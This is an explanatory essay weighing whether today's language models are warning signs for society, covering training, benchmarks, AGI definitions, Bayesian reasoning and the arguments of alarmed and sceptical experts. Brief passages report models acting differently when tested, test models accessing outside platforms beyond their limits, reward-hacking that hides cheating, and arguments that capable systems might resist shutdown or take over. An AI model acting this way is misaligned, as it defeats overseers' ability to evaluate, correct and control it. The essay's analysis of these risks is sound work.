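# Are the Capabilities of Today's Language Models Warning Signs for Society?

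## What language models do and what makes an observation a warning sign

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People first used them mainly to draft and summarise text, but the newest ones also produce research-level mathematics and carry out long programming jobs. Some researchers and officials take this as a reason to prepare for far more capable systems. Others say that the models remain far from general human competence, or that slow adoption will give society time to adjust. They disagree about what the models can do and about what evidence would count as a warning.

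### From text prediction to agents

Developers collect text from across the internet, clean it and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. In pre-training, the network receives a passage and produces a probability for every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually followed would have received a higher probability, and the process repeats with the next passage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. It may well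 respond to a question with more questions, because the web contains many lists of questions.

In post-training, developers train the base model on sample instructions with good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the answer is scored, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The score may reflect what human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, whether an automatic check finds the answer correct. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect with a riddle about something dark in the morning that someone grinds and then drowns. A model without intermediate steps answered "a sugar cube", while a reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each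 with the clues, and chose coffee.

Pre-training treats essays, proofs and programs alike, as sequences of tokens to predict, and the training text contains enormous numbers of each. A model predicts the last line of a worked equation better if its weights have captured some algebra, and the same weights can also capture how a legal argument runs. Post-training is less uniform across tasks, since a computer can easily check a sum or run a piece of code millions of times, while the merit of an essay is a matter of judgement. Bengio and colleagues find that reasoning models have made significant progress in formal fields, where someone can verify each step. This difference in how easily work can be checked is one likely reason that models perform at expert level on some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, a pattern researchers often call jaggedness.

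A model on its own only returns text. It becomes an agent when developers wrap it in software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a browser or a command line and lets it work through many steps. The user states a goal, and the model produces a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next command. An agent fixing a faulty program might read the code, change a line, run the tests, get an error message and try a different line, without anyone stepping in. Long tasks are hard for agents because errors compound. If each step goes right 99% of the time and the agent cannot correct its mistakes, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore let an agent finish much longer tasks.

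### What the strongest models can do, and how researchers measure it

As of December 2026, the strongest models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 line. All three companies issued their latest releases within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its model solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In another Anthropic demonstration, reported in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, more than 1,000 agents built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days. Companies choose which demonstrations they publish, so these show the models at their best. Still, as recently as February,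 Bengio and colleagues listed independent projects of several days among the things that AI systems could not do. Results in ordinary use are more mixed. The technology publisher Every, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that Astra stopped too soon when asked for a complete program. Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (2026) describes early testers' complaints about unproductive loops and confusing replies.

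Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles made by the ARC Prize Foundation, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it with two kinds of scaffolding. According to figures that thezvi reproduces, the model scored 100% with scaffolding adapted to OpenAI's own tools and 70.3% with the standard scaffolding. A score therefore measures a model together with the software around it. The same results illustrate saturation, the point at which top models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, trailed Astra by more than fifteen points with the standard scaffolding but by less than two with the adapted scaffolding. The models still differed in ability, but both scored too close to the maximum on the easier version of the test for the difference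 to show.

Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human review. Scores can also rise because test questions leak into the training data, in which case a model may reproduce memorised answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers neither track nor disclose such contamination.

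### Definitions of AGI, and three stages of change

Much of the public argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for AGI, so whether a system qualifies is a matter of judgment. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether the model qualified, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

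Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions of artificial general intelligence, which would require measuring different things. OpenAI's founding charter refers to systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, but does not specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed comparing AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. A related term, "transformative AI", is defined by its effects on the world, which must be at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasts depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task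 and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

A system could pass the cognitive test without changing the economy much if hospitals, courts and firms made little use of it. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment follows when widely used products and workflows include that capability. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become measurable on a large scale. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on work until 2045 may both be right, because the first is forecasting a capability and the second a transformation.

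Current cases fall at different points along this path. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The model's capabilities were therefore available only inside the company. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) shows capable models in wider use. Between April and November, weekly requests to the company's most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, compared with 1.4-fold for requests of all kinds. Requests measure use, so they don't show whether the firms produced anything more. Benchmark gains also don't predict use very well. Across 19 types of department, the correlation between the gain in a model's score and the growth in its use was 0.34, which would account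 for about an eighth of the variation and, with so few departments, could be chance.

### A warning sign as evidence

An observation is evidence of coming trouble if it is more likely when trouble lies ahead than when it does not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

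odds of trouble after the sign = odds before the sign × (chance of the sign if trouble is coming ÷ chance of the sign if it is not)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose a policymaker initially puts the probability of serious trouble at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. One sign appears 80% of the time if trouble is coming and 40% of the time if it is not. Its ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 9 and the probability rises to 2/11, or 18%. A different sign also appears 80% of the time if trouble is coming, but only 5% of the time if it is not. Its ratio is 16, so the odds become 16 to 9 and the probability rises to 64%.

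Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 imagined futures, 100 contain trouble, and 80 of those show the sign. If 360 of the 900 harmless futures also show it, 80 of the 440 futures with the sign contain trouble. If only 45 harmless futures show it, 80 of the 125 futures with the sign contain trouble.

The two signs differ only in how likely they are in harmless futures, which are easy to forget. A startling AI result brings to mind a future in which it was the first step towards disaster, but we also need to consider how often it would appear in a future that goes well. For example, one would expect a perfect score on a puzzle benchmark before a dangerous leap in ability, but nearly as often in a future where language models become good office software. Test questions leaking into training data and developers tuning models to popular tests make such a score even more likely in the harmless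 case. The ratio of its probability in the dangerous case to its probability in the harmless one therefore falls towards 1, at which point the score is not evidence for either.

Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Four signs with likelihood ratios of 2 have a combined ratio of 16, the same as the single strong sign, provided that the four are independent of each other both when trouble is coming and when it is not. Scores in mathematics and programming are seldom independent, because one improvement in training can raise both, so counting them as separate signs exaggerates the evidence.

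If the strong sign fails to appear, the probability of a bad future falls from 10% to about 2%. This estimate assumes that the sign appears reliably when trouble is on the way, and that assumption has grown weaker for AI systems. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected because models now distinguish tests from real use more often. In an account quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports more signs of this "evaluation awareness" in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If concealment cut the chance of seeing the sign in a bad future from 80% to 30%, the sign's absence would lower the probability of that future only to about 8%.

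These percentages are illustrative, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate them. People also start from different estimates. Someone who starts at 1% and gives the strong sign the same weight as the policymaker above ends at 14%, while the policymaker ended at 64%. Two people can therefore agree about the strength of a piece of evidence and still disagree about what to do.

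### Time to act

A warning sign also has to be observable early enough for someone to notice it, decide what to do and act before the harm arrives. Six months' warning may be ample for a developer, who can halt a training run in a day, but useless to a legislature that needs two years to pass a law. For dangerous capabilities, the time available to respond may begin while a model is still in the laboratory because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, these capabilities can have consequences before wide deployment. Labour and education policymakers can respond after economic effects appear and usually have longer to adjust.

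Observers have trouble keeping up with the pace of AI development. The *International AI Safety Report* needed two updates in the autumn of 2025 because capabilities were advancing too fast for its yearly schedule. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, reported that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had together released 12 major models in six weeks.

Early signs tend to be weak because they are compatible with many futures, and by the time an observation fits only one, that future is usually close. A government may have to choose between acting on an 18% probability with years left to prepare and waiting for 64% with only months left. The choice depends largely on how much harm a false alarm would do. An inexpensive precaution that officials can reverse may be worth taking at 18%, while a drastic one might be hard to justify even at 64%.

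A warning sign is different from a warning shot, which is an actual incident, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real. Bloomberg refers to a series of warning shots in 2026, in which test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models accessed outside platforms online. Such incidents are very strong evidence that AI systems can get past their limits, but much weaker evidence that they will one day do so on a disastrous scale. They also come late, since some harm or intrusion has already happened.

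A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will take a certain step. Crossing it triggers the step whether or not anyone's estimate of the danger has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists tests for levels named High and Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the passages that thezvi quotes, the company places GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for the other two, making it the first model OpenAI has released to the public above the self-improvement threshold. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, increased monitoring, and put the model on sale.

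## The case for preparing now

The case for preparing now rests mainly on timing. A single kind of program has acquired many skills at once, and progress has been faster than most forecasters expected, but laws and institutions take years to build. Anyone who accepts all this has a reason to start before the danger is certain, because proof may come too late to help.

### The premises

The breadth of the models matters because governments usually regulate technology one use at a time. A medicines agency examines drugs, and an aviation authority examines autopilots. But a language model that improves at biology becomes more useful both to a vaccine researcher and to someone who wants to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop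 biological weapons. The models are only partly general, though, because their abilities are uneven. The same review lists counting objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in long tasks among their weak points, so a dangerous project may need a skill the models lack.

Experts have brought their forecasts forward. Sarma and colleagues note that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before, and the forecast for the full automation of labour was 48 years earlier. Tests have also become outdated quickly. MMLU, a set of questions in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020 as a difficult test of expert knowledge. GPT-3 scored about 43% at the time, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

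This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can yet tell how accurate a forecast of AGI is, and a revised date may be as wrong as the one it replaced. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had failed. Forecasters also revise their dates in both directions. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. A year later his group, the AI Futures Project, expected AI to outperform leading AI researchers during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development, according to Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026).

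In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) claims that the people who warned about AI have been right for ten years while the sceptics have been wrong. He recalls critics who called ChatGPT "spicy autocomplete" and predicted that it would not improve. Those critics were wrong, but a few memorable errors don't show how accurate each side has been overall. Someone who correctly predicted that models would master mathematics could also be wrong about whether models will escape control.

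The slowness of institutions is easier to document. Fortune (March 2023) quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that regulation would be critical and would "take time to figure out". In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate after the elections of November 2026. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it would need to pass the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united Democratic party would have to win over 11 other senators and up to 40 other representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, might pass much sooner.

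Even labour policies, which could otherwise wait for evidence, need early preparation because law-making is slow. Sarma and colleagues point out that more generous unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers can carry between jobs take years of legislative and administrative work. If officials start this work only after job losses appear, workers will be unprotected during the worst of the change.

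### Who makes the argument, and what they fear

The argument reached a wide public in 2023. An open letter in March called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, left Google in April so that he could speak about the dangers. He said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were "way off" (*Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous*, Scientific American).

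Some people who want society to prepare now worry about what people will do with models much like today's. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei recalled the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, and argued that AI could remove the obstacles that limit such groups. ČT24's *Šéf přední AI firmy varuje před enormními riziky AI* quotes him as saying that a disturbed loner who lacks discipline and skill would then have the abilities of a PhD virologist. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, points to cyberattacks in late 2025 in which hackers, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's programming agent. He said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that the models' usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such attacks.

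Others are more worried about what today's systems will lead to. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and uses it to convey that several basic disputes remain open. Hinton stresses that a system can be intelligent without sharing human goals. According to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, he told European leaders in November 2026 that a superintelligent system would control them. Hinton had until recently put such risks about a decade away, but began to consider much earlier dates after reading the forecasts of Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI agency. Cho's *AI’s dangerous rush is already raising alarms*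 discusses a remark by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who compared AI to an "alien" intelligence. If the comparison is apt, experience with people is a poor guide to what such a system will do.

Christiano's argument starts from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores, which a model can sometimes get by cheating. Developers can penalise the cheating they catch, but this may teach the model to cheat in ways that are harder to spot. In lectures published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he concludes that no available remedy is dependable yet, and that the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast as they could.

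Amodei and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg share both worries. Amodei expects AI to surpass people at nearly everything within a few years if exponential progress continues, though he says it is uncertain whether it will. In September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down, and warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Sandberg, in *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid*, gives an older argument about systems that help to build their successors. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a very capable system might gather resources and resist being stopped, whatever its goal. He adds that AI poses a risk even if superintelligence is not near, because terrorists, hackers and authoritarian states already use it.

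The worry that criminals will misuse existing models needs different evidence from the worry about their successors. If all progress stopped tomorrow, criminals could keep using existing models, but most of the fear about successors would go away. A documented cyberattack therefore supports the first worry directly and the second only a little. The *International AI Safety Report* finds early signs of some abilities relevant to loss of control, though not at levels that would make it possible. Veiga quotes the report's description of the risk as "unusually ambiguous".

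These people also differ on what should be done. The report makes no policy recommendations, although Bengio, speaking for himself, favours an international agreement. Sandberg asks Swedish policymakers to plan for a radically different world. Amodei wants a slower pace, and Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later if they must. Irving wants an immediate pause. Someone could accept every premise above and still think a pause would do more harm than good.

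### The evidence dilemma and unequal costs

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. More research helps, but some of the missing evidence may emerge only when the harm occurs. Sandberg, quoted in Omni's *AI-forskaren*, says that by the time an incident is too big to ignore, it is probably too late to intervene. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, doubts that the science needed to show that advanced systems are reliable will be ready in time. In Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he recommends working on ways to control the systems and limit the damage instead.

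The dilemma alone doesn't favour early action, since both choices can go wrong. Advocates add that one mistake would cost far more than the other. Friedman, in *It’s Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, would rather be remembered for a false alarm than be eaten by the wolf. Mekelberg, in *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*, observes that people may leave the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 10%, but would treat a 10% chance of extinction very differently. The reasoning fits into one line:

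prepare if p × L > C

Here p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss that preparation would prevent if the harm occurred, and C is the cost of preparing. L is usually smaller than the total damage, because preparation rarely prevents all of it.

Suppose a government could spend $200 million on a team to test models and plan for AI-assisted attacks on the power grid. It estimates a 5% chance of a major attack in the next ten years, which would cause $20 billion in damage, and expects the team to avert a quarter of that damage, or $5 billion. The expected saving is 5% of $5 billion, or $250 million, which is $50 million more than the team costs. The team breaks even if the chance of an attack is 4%, which is its cost divided by the damage it would avert. If the chance were only 2%, the expected saving would be $100 million, and the government should spend the money elsewhere. The expected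 saving would also be $100 million if the chance were 5% but the team would avert only a tenth of the damage.

The government could also wait for a warning sign. If the sign were perfect, appearing before every attack and at no other time, the government would pay the $200 million in only 5% of futures, an expected cost of $10 million. If a late start still averted $3 billion, the expected saving would be $150 million, so waiting would yield a net $140 million, compared with $50 million from starting now. If a late start averted only $1 billion, waiting would yield $40 million, and starting now would be slightly better. Unequal costs therefore justify acting early only if institutions are also slow, or signs are late or unreliable.

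### Objections, and measures that pay off anyway

Sarma and colleagues record several objections to this reasoning. Money and staff devoted to speculative dangers are not available for present problems or for useful applications of AI. Regulation can favour large firms, which can afford lawyers and compliance departments, over startups. Rules that make it harder to publish models openly may concentrate power in a few laboratories, and badly drafted rules could hinder people who use AI for defence. Some losses, such as inventions that researchers never pursued, cannot be counted. All of these belong in C in the inequality, and a government that includes only its own spending will underestimate C.

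People can also use the inequality to justify almost any precaution. If someone values the loss at $1,000 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of averting it is worth $1 billion. Few people can tell a one-in-a-million chance from one in a billion, so the answer depends on a number nobody knows. By the same arithmetic, a tiny chance that a rule blocks a vital defence against the catastrophe would count just as heavily against the rule.

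Sarma and colleagues reply that governments can begin with measures that are useful in every scenario, including technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capability trends, and forums for international coordination. Part of the money is then well spent even if the danger never comes. If $120 million of the $200 million bought skills that paid for themselves against ordinary cyberattacks, the net cost would be $80 million and the break-even probability would fall from 4% to 1.6%.

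In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set criteria for low-regret measures. A measure should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap or clearly useful even if the risk proves unlikely. It should not put cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that others could easily misuse. They list 23 measures that they think meet these criteria, including more public information about the automation of AI research and better technology for verifying international agreements. They are unsure whether deliberately slowing AI would do more good than harm.

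These measures answer the objections about cost well, but Sarma and colleagues concede that many of them would not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. A testing institute that needs four years to recruit and train its staff is little help against a danger two years away. Irving and Christiano want to slow development partly for that reason, but a slowdown would be expensive even if the danger turned out to be small.

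### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Many prominent warnings come from firms that sell the technology, so a sceptic may suspect that they are advertising, or an attempt to invite rules that established firms can meet and newcomers cannot. Sandberg describes a general version of this suspicion in politics and finance, where people assume that every statement is strategic. Cho thinks the warnings are too serious to dismiss as a plot to hold back latecomers such as China. 444's *Mesterséges intelligencia és a modernitás irracionalitása* (2026) argues that those who profit most from a technology rarely draw attention to its darkest consequences, which is a reason to take them seriously when they do.

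Both views depend on how likely an executive would be to give the same warning if the danger were small. If warnings attract investors or lead to rules that suit the company, an executive would be quite likely to give one anyway, so it is weak evidence of danger. If warnings mostly frighten customers and regulators, they are stronger evidence. Both effects probably operate, and an outsider can't easily tell which is larger.

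Commercial motives don't explain some of the warnings well. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hinton left Google before he spoke out, and Bengio is a university professor. Their independence makes it more likely that they are sincere, but they could still be making the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues caution that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Several warnings from one circle of colleagues should therefore not count as separate signs.

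Commercial interest can also distort the evidence everyone relies on. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Independent testing would help establish what the models can do, whatever their makers' motives, but it would not show whether a proposed rule favours large firms, since a rule prompted by a sincere warning can do that as easily as one prompted by lobbying.

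## The case that language models remain far from general human competence

Independent testing can establish that a model solves a set of problems, but people disagree about what those results imply. The best-known sceptics generally accept that language models write useful code and solve hard mathematics problems. They doubt that this brings the models close to the competence of an ordinary adult, who can learn a new job, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and notice when a question makes no sense. If they are right, a model's brilliant proof is weaker evidence that AGI is near than it seems.

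### The first-step fallacy

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades criticising AI researchers for what he called, after the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first-step fallacy. This is the belief that early success with an approach shows that it will reach the goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Each branch brings the monkey closer to the moon, and a chart of its height would show steady progress until it reached the top of the tree.

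Early success is likely whether a method eventually reaches the goal or stops halfway, so it is weak evidence that the method will reach it. But pointing out the fallacy doesn't show where a method will stop, and some first steps do lead to the goal. Success is stronger evidence when a critic has said in advance where the method will fail and the method then gets past that point.

Chess is the classic example of a skill that people once thought needed general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second, scored them with rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters, and chose the move leading to the best position it could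 force. Deep Blue couldn't hold a conversation, and its success did little to help anyone build a machine that could.

The comparison with Deep Blue shows that a task may demand broad ability from a person but not from a machine. It doesn't show that language models are narrow, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the same language model can write essays, proofs and programs. The comparison also shows that a machine can beat every human at a task without thinking as people do, so a model that is good at breaking into computers could be dangerous even if it doesn't think like a person.

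### What a test measures in a machine

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applies the same reasoning to exams. In psychology, a test has construct validity if it accurately measures the wider ability it is meant to. Researchers at the University of Sydney (2026) note that a student who does well in the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, because its designers had human candidates in mind. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Mitchell points out that such tests rely on the candidate not having memorised large parts of the internet. She recalls that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.

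Mitchell's 2025 keynote, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, draws on Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 judged the horse's abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching for tiny changes in the questioner's expression and using them as cues to stop tapping.

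Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis ran a similar check on language models, using puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" GPT-3 had done about as well as people or better on these puzzles. When Mitchell and Lewis shuffled the order of the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. In another study, Mitchell's group asked people and newer models, including OpenAI's o3, to solve puzzles with coloured grids and explain the rule. When the models got the right answer, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

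These experiments used models that are now old, so they support Mitchell's method better than they support any claim about the latest systems. Some of the models' unintended rules also fit the examples. Her argument would be much weaker if a model's exam score predicted its performance on unfamiliar related work about as well as a person's score does, and if rewording the questions made little difference to the model's score.

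Others want to drop the comparison with people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call for tests designed for AI. An article in Science, described in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), objects to measuring progress by whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked on a single scale. If there is no such scale, how far models are from human competence has to be judged separately for each ability.

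Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has long argued that language models are unreliable outside familiar cases. An average score can hide this weakness. Suppose a model gets 98% of familiar requests right but only 40% of unfamiliar ones. On a test of 950 familiar and 50 unfamiliar requests, it scores 95%. If half of a user's requests are unfamiliar, the same model gets only 69% right.

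*The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cites studies in which firms saw little return on AI as support for its warnings about reliability. This evidence is indirect, since a firm can also get little return from a reliable tool by using it badly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, offers more telling support because he is admitting a weakness in the kind of system he builds. Mitchell quotes him as saying in autumn 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Marcus's case would weaken if models handled unfamiliar requests almost as well as familiar ones, or if they could reliably flag the answers they were likely to get wrong.

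### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that predicting text doesn't give a machine a usable model of the physical world. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). Planning depends on such predictions; for example, someone carrying a full cup across a room can anticipate what will happen if they tilt it or walk faster, and move accordingly. A language model can describe spilled coffee, but LeCun doubts that it can work out the result of an action in a situation nobody has written about.

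He supports this with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site ITHome reported in November 2026. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to about 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerve carries two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone.

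The internet contains fewer bytes, but bytes are a poor measure of how much anyone can learn. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while a sentence can condense years of experience. Children born blind receive no visual data and still grow up to be competent adults. Sutskever disagrees with LeCun, arguing that a network can predict text accurately only by learning about the world the text describes. Leading models also train on images now, so an argument about text alone doesn't fully apply to them. Even so, Mitchell reported in 2025 that models did much better on grid puzzles when researchers converted the pictures to numbers.

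Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers language models a dead end. He has a stake in the question, because he left Meta to build "world models", systems that learn physics from video, at his own company, AMI Labs. A robot controlled by a language model would be strong evidence against his view if it could enter an unfamiliar house, plan a morning's housework and cope with objects it had never seen. If the robot relied on a separate world model to do this, its success would support him.

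LeCun also said in Seoul that today's AI mostly combines and repeats existing human knowledge, the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported. This claim is harder to test because most new proofs by human mathematicians also combine known ideas. A model could solve an open problem that way without showing that he was wrong.

### Learning that lasts

A language model doesn't get better at a job over its first few months, as a new employee usually does, because its developers freeze its weights when they release it. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* explains that the documents users give a model, and the preferences they ask it to remember, leave those weights unchanged. Dwarkesh Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that large companies hadn't transformed their work with AI because the models lacked abilities such as learning on the job, not because managers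 were stodgy. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools for his own production work, and found it hard to get humanlike work from the models.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint when Patel interviewed him in October 2025. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that models had "so many cognitive deficits". Coding assistants kept misunderstanding a program he was writing because it didn't use the standard methods they had learned from the internet.

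An agent can partly make up for this by keeping notes in a file and rereading them. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferred format, but less well for skills, which are hard to write down. Updating the weights might help more, but new training can damage what a network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, but he calls forgetting "totally curable". He has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning. Mint describes a 2025 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which models wrote their own training notes and used them to update their weights. A small model that had solved none of a set of puzzles then solved over 70% of them.

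Getting better at one set of puzzles is much less than learning a job. For a fairer test, a firm could use a model for six months and then compare it with a fresh copy given the same notes. If the experienced model did better work and had kept its old skills, the argument that models lack this kind of learning would fail. That change would itself be a warning sign because, as Mint adds, tests before release could no longer show what such a model might later be able to do.

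### Predictions that failed, and predictions that stand

In January 2022, Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explained that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He said a machine trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", was "never gonna learn about this". GPT-4, released 14 months later, could answer questions of this kind. LeCun's example was on the internet by then, but memory of one interview wouldn't explain correct answers about trays, carpets and lorries.

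In March 2022, Marcus published the article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". As a forecast about systems built mainly on deep learning, the use of large neural networks, it was wrong, because the systems of 2026 do far more than those of 2022. But Marcus argued for combining neural networks with conventional programming, and he says companies have since done so.

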